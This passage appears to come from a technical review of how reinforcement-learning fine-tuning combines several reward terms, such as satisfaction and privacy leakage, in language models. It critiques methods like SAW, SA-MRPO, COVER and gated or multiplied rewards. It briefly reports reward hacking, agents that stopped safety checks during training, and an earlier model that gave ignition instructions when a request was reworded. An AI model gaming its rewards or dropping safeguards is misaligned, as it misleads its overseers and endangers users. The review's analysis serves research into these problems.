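where τ controls how strongly the weights react. Suppose the clinic measures privacy as 1 − leakage, so that higher is better. Satisfaction has just risen from 0.60 to 0.75 and privacy has stayed at 0.90. Then h is 0.8 for satisfaction and 1 for privacy, and with τ = 1 the next weights are 0.90 and 1.10. If privacy had slipped from 0.90 to 0.80 instead, its weight would have been 1.16. The rule therefore helps terms that stall or get worse, whatever level they have reached.

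This only works for positive scores. If a builder scores privacy as a penalty and the score worsens from −0.1 to −0.2, h is 0.5 and the weight on privacy falls. One of the three rewards Zhao and colleagues used has this problem, because it is the negative of the drift from the original model.

Zhao and colleagues' system writes short explanations for recommendations, such as why a user might like a restaurant. The rewards were relevance to a chosen feature, closeness to the original model, and variety of wording. On Yelp reviews, the changing weights raised the share of explanations that mentioned the feature from 80.3% to 85.1%. A score for overlap with real reviews rose from 8.11 to 12.37, and training became more stable. They kept fixed weights for a second task, matching the tone of an explanation to the predicted rating, because these already balanced the rewards well.

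Stage-aware weighting, or SAW, looks at how much a term still varies. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, compute each term's coefficient of variation over the batch, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean:

CV_k = σ_k / μ_k

w_k = CV_k / (CV₁ + … + CV_K)

If satisfaction has a mean of 0.60 and a spread of 0.12, its CV is 0.20. If privacy has a mean of 0.95 and a spread of 0.05, its CV is 0.053, so satisfaction gets a weight of 0.79 and privacy gets 0.21. If privacy later reaches a mean of 0.99 and a spread of 0.01 while satisfaction stays the same, privacy's weight falls to 0.05. Under GRPO, a smaller spread already reduces a term's influence, so SAW reduces it a second time.

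He and colleagues argue that once a model has nearly mastered a reward term, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which GDPO then magnifies. In one of their examples, fluctuations of 0.05 on such a term become advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from a term on which the responses really differ.

SAW needs positive scores, so it shifts any term that can be negative by its lowest possible value. He and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the CV of terms with a very low minimum, which is a particular problem for penalties. Suppose 1% of responses break a rule once. If the score can record at most one breach, its CV after the shift is 0.10 and its weight against satisfaction is 0.33. If the score can record up to ten breaches, the CV is 0.01 and the weight is 0.05, although the assistant behaves the same way in both cases.

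They tested SAW on the tool-using task that Liu and colleagues had used for GDPO. These are the overall accuracies on a public benchmark, averaged over four evaluation runs:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |

SAW scored higher than equal weights in all four comparisons, but two of the gains are 0.2 points or less. Equal weights did slightly better on parts of the benchmark. With GDPO on the larger model, for instance, accuracy on multi-turn conversations was 4.25% with equal weights and 4.12% with SAW. On a second task, summarising Reddit posts, SAW raised the combined score for quality and brevity from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same model judge scored both training and testing, so part of the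 gain could come from learning what that judge scores highly. SAW adds less than 3% to the time of a training step.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use a more direct measure of how much is left to learn. Their method, SA-MRPO, normalises each term as GDPO does and multiplies the builders' weight by

(1 − s_k)^γ

where s_k is the term's average score as a fraction of its possible range and γ sets the strength of the effect. If satisfaction averages 0.60, privacy averages 0.95 and γ is 1, the factors are 0.40 and 0.05, so privacy loses seven eighths of its weight relative to satisfaction. In mathematics experiments, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with gains of up to 5%, and the easier terms stayed close to the levels they had reached. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per setting.

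### Hypervolume and gradients

Lu et al. (2025) propose two further methods of dynamic reward weighting. One uses hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of outcomes dominates, measured from a reference point that is no better than any of them on any term. With two terms, it is an area. For the clinic, take satisfaction and 1 − leakage as the two scores and (0, 0) as the reference point. Option A, at (0.60, 1.00), dominates a rectangle with an area of 0.60. C, at (0.90, 0.50), adds a strip 0.30 wide and 0.50 high, for a total of 0.75. B, at (0.70, 0.80), adds another 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. B therefore counts towards the hypervolume, although no weighted sum ranks it first.

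After each training step, the trainer tests the model on a validation set and works out how much hypervolume the new scores add to the best ones so far. It then multiplies every reward in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5·tanh(gain in hypervolume)

Tanh is 0 at zero and rises towards 1, so the multiplier is 0.5 when there is no gain and stays below 2. Lu and colleagues set the floor at 0.5 because zero rewards made responses longer and worse. If training has already found A and C and now reaches B, the multiplier is 0.5 + 1.5·tanh(0.03) ≈ 0.545. With a leakage weight of 0.5, the rewards of A and B fall from 0.60 to 0.33, and the reward of C falls from 0.65 to 0.35.

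C still scores highest, because the multiplier scales the whole weighted sum and doesn't change the exchange rate. The method rewards the model for having reached B but doesn't steer it towards B. Under the standard form of GRPO, the multiplier shouldn't change the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. In an algorithm without that division, the multiplier works like a temporary change in the learning rate.

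Lu and colleagues tested the hypervolume method in their mathematics experiments, which rewarded Qwen3-8B (eight billion parameters) for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They compared it with fixed weights under three training algorithms (GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO) and three sets of weights. The hypervolume method did better on all three terms in four of the nine settings, while fixed weights did better on at least one term in the other five. Under GRPO with accuracy-focused weights, accuracy was 0.850 with the hypervolume method and 0.832 with fixed weights, and the average response was 619 tokens rather than 701. With efficiency-focused weights, responses were longer under the hypervolume method, at 731 tokens rather than 650. Since the multiplier should cancel under GRPO, differences of this size probably come mostly from chance.

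The other method does change the exchange rates. The gradient of a term, g_k, is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that term fastest. At each step the trainer computes

I_k = g_k · (g₁ + … + g_K)

multiplies each weight by e^(η·I_k/μ), and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding them up, η is a learning rate, and μ dampens the change. A term gains weight if its own gradient is large or if improving it also improves the others.

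Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (3, 1) for satisfaction and (−1, 1) for privacy. The gradients sum to (2, 2), so I is 8 for satisfaction and 0 for privacy. With η/μ = 0.1, the weights change from 0.50 each to 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.31 for privacy. Privacy loses weight because it partly conflicts with satisfaction. A term that the model has nearly mastered also tends to lose weight, because its gradient is close to zero. In the mathematics experiments, the weight on brevity quickly fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

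In the GRPO results, the last row of the table is not directly comparable with the others because the training settings differed. It comes from the hypervolume experiments, where Lu and colleagues used a constant learning rate and normal clipping. For the other rows, they used a falling learning rate and practically switched clipping off.

| Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
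| Fixed, accuracy-focused | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, balanced | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, efficiency-focused | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed, efficiency-focused, usual training settings | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

Training with the gradient method led to much shorter responses than training with fixed weights under the same settings. But fixed weights did almost exactly as well under the usual settings, so much of the advantage may come from settings that didn't suit the baselines. Under REINFORCE, the gradient method had the highest accuracy, at 0.802 compared with 0.764 for the best fixed weights. Under RLOO, efficiency-focused fixed weights were more accurate, at 0.830 compared with 0.820 for the gradient method.

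He and colleagues also found that the method made each training step 159% to 189% slower, though it reached its best results about six steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70. In their tool-using experiments, it was slightly less accurate overall than SAW in all four comparisons, and on the larger model with GRPO it did worse than equal weights (35.60% compared with 36.27%). Kong and colleagues likewise criticize dynamic weighting in general for adding computation without guaranteeing improvement.

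A third approach is to look for changes that improve every term at once. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) starts from an older idea: choose non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. If that gradient isn't zero, a small step along it improves all the terms. If it is zero, the model is at a Pareto stationary point, where no small step can improve them all. Comparing full gradients takes a lot of computation in a model with billions of parameters, so the paper's method, PAMA, uses advantages instead.

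PAMA first sets negative advantages to zero, then picks the weights that make the combined advantage as small as possible. Applied to one response at a time, this puts all the weight on the term with the lowest advantage. A response with advantages of 1.2 for satisfaction and 0.3 for privacy gets a combined advantage of 0.3, and one with 1.2 and −0.1 gets zero. In a group of A, B and C, each is below average on either satisfaction or privacy, so the model learns nothing from any of them.

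He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point under certain assumptions, and report that it beat a fixed weighted sum at training GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews. A Pareto stationary point can still be poor, because the guarantee sets no minimum for any term. Lu and colleagues rebuilt PAMA from its description and measured an accuracy of 0.34 to 0.38 on their mathematics problems, less than half that of fixed weights.

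### When some terms get worse

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested whether these methods prevent what they call cross-objective interference, where training on a combined reward improves some terms while others get worse. If fixed weights were the main problem with a weighted sum, these methods should prevent it.

Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining several aims. Five work on the rewards: a weighted sum with equal weights, Lu and colleagues' gradient-based weights, PAMA, Lagrange multipliers (penalty weights that rise while a score breaks its limit) and smooth Chebyshev scalarisation, which concentrates on the worst term. Lu and Jiang class the other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) as methods that work on the gradients. MGDA comes from general research on optimising several objectives, and the other three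 come from work on training one network for several tasks.

The main experiment used mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, and three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Lu and Jiang counted a run as showing interference if one reward term fell from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than its usual fluctuation, while another term improved. Across ten methods, including their own, 19 of the 30 runs met this definition, and accuracy was the term that fell every time. Eighteen of the 19 used one of the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used the plain weighted sum on the newer Qwen3-1.7B. Results with GRPO were much the same, with interference in 21 of 30 runs.

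To check that the combination was to blame, they also trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on each reward alone:

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Clarity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

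Accuracy fell a little even when it was the only reward, so some of the decline comes from ordinary instability. Adding the other two rewards more than doubled the decline.

The conciseness score probably makes matters worse. A response earns 1 if it is shorter than the average of all earlier responses in training. That average falls as responses get shorter, so the pressure to shorten them continues. Trained on this score alone, the model ended up writing two tokens. Interference also appeared in other tasks with the same conciseness score. When a model learned to write short programs, they shrank from 73 tokens to 19 and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. In summarisation, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. A better measure of length might have prevented much of this without changing the weights.

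Accuracy also fell on two larger models, from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B. Qwen3-8B, however, improved on every measure, with accuracy rising from 0.31 to 0.80. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to how the same reward will affect another.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang explain interference with a simple formula. Let s be a response's combined score and r its score on one term. In an idealised training step, each response's probability changes by a factor of e^(η·s), where η is the step size, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. For a small η, the average of r changes by about

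η · Cov(r, s)

If responses with above-average combined scores also tend to be above average on the term, the covariance, Cov(r, s), is positive and the term improves. If the covariance is negative, the term gets worse even though the combined score goes up.

A small training step raises the probability of each response in proportion to how far its combined score, s, lies above the average. Multiplying these changes by the responses' scores on one term, r, and adding them up gives the change in the average of r, which is proportional to Cov(r, s). When s is a weighted sum, Cov(r, s) is the weighted sum of r's covariances with every term, including itself. An easy term with a large weight can therefore lower a harder one if the two are negatively correlated.

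Their example has just two responses, one good and one bad on the term in question. If the bad one has probability p, then

Cov(r, s) = p·(1 − p)·(r_good − r_bad)·(s_good − s_bad)

This is negative whenever the combined score ranks the bad response higher. In the clinic example, A is the good response for privacy and C is the bad one. With a leakage weight of 0.5, A scores 0.60 and C scores 0.65. If both start with a probability of 0.5, the covariance between privacy and the combined score is 0.25 × 0.50 × (−0.05) = −0.00625. One step with η = 1 raises the probability of C from 50% to 51.25%, and average leakage rises from 0.25 to 0.25625. After 100 such steps, the probability of C is over 99% and average leakage is almost 0.50.

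The law gives the direction of the next small step, which makes it useful for spotting problems early. It correctly predicted the decline of one term in an instruction-following task. The "helpfulness" score, which rewarded longer answers up to 150 words, had a negative covariance with the combined score on about 42% of prompts, and it ended 0.04 below where it started. But the law did not predict the main result. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 0.50 to 0.36 and coverage collapsed in the summaries, although the covariance was hardly ever negative in either case.

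Lu and Jiang suggest that some models also get stuck near solutions that favour the easy terms, especially when they initially give the best response a low probability. This could explain why the choice of model matters so much. They say that calculating the quantities in this second theory takes too much computation for modern models, so it is hard to test for now.

### COVER

Lu and Jiang turned the law into a controller called COVER. For each term, the trainer keeps a running average of the covariance between the term's score and the weight that each response gets in the update. If this average is below a target, the term's weight rises:

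new weight = old weight · e^(η_λ · (target − average))

If the average meets the target, the weight doesn't change. With a target of 0.20, an average of 0.10 and η_λ = 0.5, a weight of 0.33 rises to 0.347. With a positive target, the controller can raise a term's weight before that term starts to decline.

These are the results for different accuracy targets on the mathematics problems, averaged over three runs with the smaller Qwen2.5 base model:

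| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

COVER helped only when the target was so high that the covariance never reached it. The controller then raised the weight on accuracy at every step, so it is hard to distinguish from a schedule that steadily increases that weight. Much of the effect was to delay the fall in accuracy, which began after step 30 with equal weights, after about step 55 with a target of 0.20, and after about step 100 with a target of 0.40. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly reports that the choice of fixed weights affected when a secondary reward took over from the main one, but not the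 end result of training.

Lu and Jiang tested whether the timing of weight changes matters by fixing the weights at their averages under COVER in the instruction-following task. The model then followed 67.6% of its instructions, compared with 71.4% under COVER and 69.3% with equal weights. However, these gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, and the fixed averages did better on helpfulness.

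In the programming task, COVER reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, again reducing conciseness. It didn't prevent the loss of coverage in the summaries. Coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, while the controller raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 raised average final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but with a target of 0.40, accuracy at step 210 averaged 0.160, about half the 0.307 for equal weights. Even when COVER works, builders have to find the right target for each model, although changing the weights during training should have made that kind of tuning unnecessary.

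### Safeguards that look finished

Shifting weight towards terms that can still improve makes sense for accuracy or brevity. It makes less sense for privacy or ethics, because a low leakage rate, for example, may depend on the reward continuing to penalise leaks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't force the model to maintain its performance on terms it has already learned.

Suppose the clinic's assistant chooses only between A and C, and the builders give privacy twice the weight of satisfaction. Under GDPO, A gets the higher advantage in every group that contains both, so training drives leakage towards zero. With SA-MRPO's factor added (γ = 1), privacy's factor is zero when the assistant always chooses A, because privacy is then perfect. If a few C responses appear, satisfaction has nearly all the weight, so training favours C. Leakage rises until privacy has regained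 enough weight to balance satisfaction, which happens when the assistant picks C about 31% of the time and average leakage is 0.15.

A mild version of the rule can also make training discourage a response it would otherwise reinforce. Suppose a careful but unhelpful letter has an advantage of 1.5 on privacy and −1.0 on satisfaction. With equal weights, the total is positive, so GDPO reinforces the letter. If privacy averages 0.95 and satisfaction 0.60, a formula from Wang and colleagues shows that the total changes sign at γ = ln(1.5)/ln(0.40/0.05) ≈ 0.19. At any higher γ, training discourages the letter.

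Average scores are a poor measure of rare harms. *TAP* (2026) studies agents that can either act on a request directly or check first. Acting directly is faster and usually harmless, but it does damage in a risky version of the task that comes up in about 10% of episodes. In training on three benchmarks, harmful episodes made up only 10%, 2% and 4% of the weight in the average reward. Agents trained with GRPO stopped checking and became less safe. If a safety score averaged 0.98, SAW and SA-MRPO would probably cut its weight further because it would be close to its maximum.

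No published work appears to have tested these rules on a privacy term, and the few tests on safety are not very informative. Lu and colleagues used SafeSQL, a set of programming tasks that scores database code on correct results and on resistance to attacks hidden in the input. Both of their methods found better trade-offs than fixed weights did, which is encouraging, but the tasks test security against only one kind of attack. The rewards that He and Maghsudi used for PAMA included a harmlessness score.

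Lu and Jiang tested COVER on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and conciseness. The harmlessness score was 0.999 both before and after training, with or without COVER. The classifier behind the score detects toxic language, so a polite answer to a dangerous request can pass, and the model had almost no room to improve or get worse. COVER nevertheless raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, from 0.33 to 2.25, because a score that hardly varies has a covariance close to zero. SAW would tend to remove nearly all the weight. For a safeguard, adding weight unnecessarily is the safer mistake, but this experiment can't show whether the added weight protects anyone.

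Builders who want to use these rules could apply them only to terms such as satisfaction, brevity and cost, and keep the weights on safeguards fixed. They would also have to cap the other weights relative to privacy, because if the weight on satisfaction grows, a smaller gain in satisfaction can offset the same loss of privacy. COVER never lowers a weight, but when it raised accuracy's share of the total to 74%, the combined share of the other two terms fell from 67% to 26%. If builders can say how much leakage is acceptable, they could instead adjust the privacy weight according to whether the assistant meets that limit, not whether its score is still improving.

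## Products, gates and curved penalties

Weights that change during training still set a constant exchange rate at each step, so they never give the highest score to option B, the letter that sends only part of the patient's data. With a nonlinear reward, the exchange rate can depend on the outcome. The penalty can be small for the first leaked detail and large for the tenth, or it can be zero when leakage is low enough. Builders have to choose the formula carefully, because formulas that sound equally sensible can give different letters the highest score.

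### Four formulas for one letter

These are the scores of the three options under a weighted sum and four nonlinear rules. The last column shows how much added satisfaction would offset one more unit of leakage, starting from B.

| Rule | A | B | C | Exchange rate at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Squared leakage, w = 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.525 | 0.60 |
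| Product | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Gate at leakage 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Chebyshev, equal weights | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.50 | No amount is enough |

The squared penalty is the smallest change from a weighted sum:

R = satisfaction − w·leakage²

The penalty now rises at a rate of 2w times the current leakage. At w = 1.5, that rate is zero when nothing has leaked, 0.6 at a leakage of 0.20 and 1.5 at 0.50. B scores higher than A when w is below 0.10/0.04 = 2.5, and higher than C when w is above 0.20/0.21 ≈ 0.95, so B scores highest at any weight between those two values.

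This works because squaring moves the points. On an axis of squared leakage, B is at 0.04 and C is at 0.25. The line from A to C is at a height of about 0.65 where it passes B, so B, at 0.70, is now above it. The reward is still a weighted sum, but of satisfaction and squared leakage. For these three options, any power above about 1.2 would let B win at some weight, though a deeper dent in the front would need a higher power.

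A product has no weight to choose:

R = satisfaction × (1 − leakage)

A scores highest under this formula. The formula still trades satisfaction against leakage, at a rate of satisfaction ÷ (1 − leakage) points of satisfaction per point of leakage. The rate is 0.60 at A and 1.80 at C, so the formula penalizes further leakage more when the letter is good and when a lot has already leaked. Builders who find this too strict can raise (1 − leakage) to a power k, which acts as a weight. B wins when k is between about 0.53 and 0.69, C wins below that range and A wins above it.

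A gate is a condition that a response must meet before it can earn anything else:

R = satisfaction if leakage is at most 0.20, and 0 otherwise

Leakage up to the threshold is not penalized, but a letter that leaks more gets no reward, however good it is. B wins only because of where the threshold is. A would win if the threshold were 0.19, and C would win if it were 0.50.

Chebyshev scalarisation starts from an ideal point, which combines the best available value of each term. Here that is a satisfaction of 0.90 and a leakage of 0. An option's score depends on its largest shortfall from the ideal:

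R = −max(0.90 − satisfaction, leakage)

A falls 0.30 short on satisfaction, C falls 0.50 short on leakage, and B falls 0.20 short on both. B wins because its largest shortfall is the smallest of the three. If the builders multiply the leakage shortfall by a weight w, B still wins for any w between 0.4 and 1.5.

Chebyshev scalarisation can reach any point on the Pareto front, even where the front is dented. Builders can select a given point by dividing each shortfall by its size at that point, so that all the shortfalls there equal 1. An option with a smaller maximum would have to be better on every term, and no option beats a point on the front on every term. If a shortfall is zero, builders can set the ideal slightly beyond the best available value. However, only the largest scaled shortfall affects the score. A letter with a satisfaction of 0.70 and a leakage of 0.10 would tie with B, although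 it leaks half as much. Adding a small weighted sum to the score breaks such ties.

### Squared leakage in a trained system

*Privacy-R1* uses a squared penalty in a setting much like the clinic's. A small neural network reads the user's request and decides, sentence by sentence, whether to send the text to a remote model or keep it on a local one. The local model then puts the final answer together. The reward is

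R = success − λ·leakage²

Success is 1 if a judge finds the answer at least as good as one written by a strong model that saw the whole request, and 0 otherwise. Leakage is the fraction of personal details that reached the remote model. Before reinforcement learning, the network learned to imitate a rule that never sends the remote model a sentence containing a personal detail.

The default λ is 5. If a request contains five personal details, sending the first lowers the reward by 0.2, the second by 0.6, the third by 1.0, the fourth by 1.4 and the fifth by 1.8. Sending the first detail is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. The second has to add more than 60 points, and the gain from the third can at most equal its penalty.

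The main test used 204 medical conversations into which GPT-5 had inserted invented names, dates, clinics and record numbers. With Qwen2-7B as the local model, the results at different values of λ were:

| λ | Answers at least as good as the target | Average leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 89.6% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 79.2% | 1.2% |

The local model alone reached 60.1%, so even the most cautious setting gained a lot from the remote model while leaking very little. The last reductions in leakage lowered quality the most for each point removed. Raising λ from 1 to 2 lowered quality by about 0.3 points per point of leakage removed, and raising it from 10 to 20 lowered it by about 1.3.

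The steady progression doesn't show that squaring helps, though. A linear penalty could also gradually change these averages over many requests, because different requests would switch from remote to local at different weights. *Privacy-R1* provides better evidence by also training a version with a linear penalty. That version's quality was almost the same, at 88.1%, but it leaked more than 80% of the personal details in 16.2% of cases (about 33 of 204 conversations), compared with 1.1% (about two) for the squared version.

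The shape of the penalty may not fully explain this large difference. Squaring a fraction makes it smaller, so at the same λ the squared penalty is never larger than the linear one. At λ = 5, leaking 80% of the details subtracts 4 under the linear penalty and 3.2 under the squared one. Success adds at most 1, so under either penalty such a leak loses more reward than it can gain. If both versions used λ = 5, the linear version's large leaks were therefore failures of training, not behaviour that its reward encouraged. With a linear λ near 1, some of those leaks would have increased the total reward. Testing both penalties at several values of λ would help to separate these explanations.

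A squared penalty is also small for the first leak. At λ = 5, sending one detail out of ten lowers the reward by only 0.05, even if that detail is a diagnosis. Builders can add a linear term to make the penalty for the first leak larger, or give sensitive details more weight before squaring.

*Privacy-R1* warns that its method reduces leakage but offers no guarantee against it. The agent may still send personal details when the expected gain is large enough, so the paper advises against using the method where data must never leak.

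### Each conversation or the average

A curved penalty discourages large leaks only if the trainer applies it to each conversation. Take the policy that uses A for 60% of patients and C for the other 40%, with an average satisfaction of 0.72 and an average leakage of 0.20. The trainer can score each conversation and then average the scores, or average satisfaction and leakage first and then score the result. Hayes and colleagues call the first quantity the expected scalarised return and the second the scalarised expected return. The two can be far apart under the nonlinear rules:

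| Rule | B | Mixture, scored per conversation | Mixture, scored on averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared leakage, w = 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Gate at leakage 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Chebyshev, equal weights | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.20 |

B beats the mixture under all four rules when each conversation gets its own score. When the rules are applied to averages instead, the mixture wins under three and ties under the fourth. It would also win under the fourth if it used C for 37.5% of patients instead of 40%.

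For the squared penalty, a standard identity explains the gap:

average of leakage² = (average leakage)² + variance of leakage

Scoring each conversation penalises both the average leakage and its variance, while scoring the averages leaves out the variance. For the mixture, the average contributes 0.04 to the penalty and the variance contributes 0.06, so more than half of the penalty comes from treating patients differently.

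GRPO scores each response separately, so a curved penalty normally applies to each conversation. Builders can instead compute average leakage over a whole batch, or over a month of use, and apply the curve to that average. One more unit of leakage then adds 2w times the average leakage to the penalty, whichever conversation it comes from. With w = 1.5 and an average of 0.20, this comes to 0.6, the weight at which A and C tie. Training favours A if average leakage rises above that level and C if it falls below. It can therefore settle on a policy that leaks half the private items of 40% of patients, even though the formula appears to discourage large leaks.

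An average is fine for cost, because the clinic pays one computing bill each month and an expensive conversation only adds to the total. Privacy may need to be measured across a patient's conversations, since an assistant that leaks a different fifth of the patient's details on each of five visits passes a gate at 0.20 every time but leaks all of them by the fifth.

### A gate that closes on any leak

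*Need to Know* combines a gate, a curve and a product. Its query rewriter is a Qwen model with three billion parameters. Each training request comes with a list of items the task needs and a list of sensitive items it doesn't need. The reward is

R = −1 if a detector finds any forbidden item

R = ρ^α × brevity otherwise

Here ρ is the share of needed items that the rewrite keeps, and α is between 0 and 1. An empty rewrite also gets −1. The brevity factor is 1 up to a target length and shrinks beyond it, falling to 0.37 at twice that length. This factor stops the rewriter from padding its text to include more needed items.

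The exponent makes the first needed items that a rewrite keeps worth the most. With α = 0.5, keeping the first of four items adds 0.50, and keeping the fourth adds 0.13. *Need to Know* uses this curve to strengthen the learning signal early in training, when rewrites keep few of the needed items.

For each forbidden item, the detector looks for all the item's significant words in the rewrite and uses a language model to measure how closely the rewrite matches the item in meaning. Either test can close the gate. Forbidden items that share words with needed ones don't count, so the rewriter doesn't lose points for keeping something the task requires.

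The detector flagged leaks by the trained rewriter in 8.0% of general requests and 4.2% of medical ones. When a seven-billion-parameter local model wrote the final answers, accuracy on medical questions was 62.0%, compared with 47.3% when that model worked alone.

An ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, showed that both halves of the reward matter. Without the privacy gate, the rewriter mostly copied the request, and leaks became six to eight times as common. Without the reward for needed items, it wrote almost nothing. Leaks were at their lowest, but the share of needed items kept in medical requests fell from 71.0% to 29.9%. *Need to Know* takes this as support for its constrained design over a linear trade-off. However, a weighted sum missing either term would probably fail in the same way, so the ablation doesn't show that the gate works better than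 a weight.

The gate also doesn't stop training from favouring some risk of a leak. No gain can make up for a leak within a single rewrite, but training maximises the average reward over many requests, and the rewriter can't always identify which items are forbidden. Suppose it has kept three of the four needed items, for a reward of 0.87 at α = 0.5, and another detail could be either the fourth needed item or a forbidden one. Including the detail gives a reward of 1 if it is needed and −1 if it is forbidden, which raises the average reward if the chance that it is forbidden is below about 7%.

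A penalty of −10 would lower that figure to about 1%, but it would also weaken the rest of the signal, because one very low score greatly increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In a group of eight with a single leak, the differences between the clean rewrites would shrink to roughly a sixth.

The other weakness of a gate is that it gives every failing response the same score. A rewrite that leaks one forbidden item gets −1, and so does one that leaks all of them, so the reward doesn't favour partial improvement. *Need to Know* samples eight rewrites per request. If a model leaks 90% of the time at the start, all eight will fail for about 43% of requests, and those requests will provide no training signal for GRPO. Starting with a model that already passes fairly often avoids most of this problem, and so does using a graded penalty early in training. A gate with a threshold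 above zero also doesn't reward lower leakage among the responses that pass. At a threshold of 0.20, a letter that leaks nothing scores no higher than an equally good letter that leaks a fifth of the patient's private items, whereas under strict priority for privacy it would score higher.

A gate also depends on the accuracy of its detector. *Need to Know* used GPT-4o-mini to check the rewrites for leaks, and it flagged at least one kind of leak in 68.4% of them. Three other methods did worse, at 70.4% to 86.2%, but 68.4% is still far above the detector's 8.0% and 4.2%. The two measures aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o-mini was given the original question and the rewrite, so it may have flagged sensitive details that the task needed. Such details could account for many of the 23.0% of rewrites it marked as verbatim leaks.

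The largest category, which is harder to dismiss, is the 39.6% of rewrites in which the judge found that several details together could identify someone. A detector that checks one item at a time will miss these cases. It also can't catch sensitive details that the rewriter invents, which appeared in 6.6% of rewrites. For example, one rewrite of a question about a sick child added a pet Chihuahua.

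False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a request has five forbidden items, close to the benchmark's average for general requests, and each check wrongly reports a leak 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 23% of rewrites that leak nothing still get −1. This gate cancels all the credit those rewrites earned, whereas a weighted sum would subtract only a limited amount for each false alarm. Training with the gate therefore pushes the rewriter towards vaguer text that sets off fewer alarms.

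### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

The best-known reward that multiplies its terms comes from OpenAI. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company changed its safety training for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. This works badly for dual-use requests, where the same information could be used harmlessly or harmfully. For example, o3 gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when slightly different wording made the same request sound suspicious.

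The new method, safe-completion training, scores the response and not the user's apparent intent. Two reward models each give a number from 0 to 1, and the reward is

R = helpfulness × safety

A response that fully follows OpenAI's safety policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a borderline response scores in between. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering safe alternatives.

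Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One version learned by refusal training and the other by safe-completion training, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. Both were tested on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness than the other version's, on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with useful safety information scores 2.

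Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the other version. The safe-completion version also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. Reviewers found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

This is good evidence for safe-completion training as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores. The two versions also differed in an earlier stage of training, where the safe-completion model learned from examples of partial answers and constructive refusals. A model trained on the same examples and then rewarded with a weighted sum of the scores might have done equally well, but the study didn't test this.

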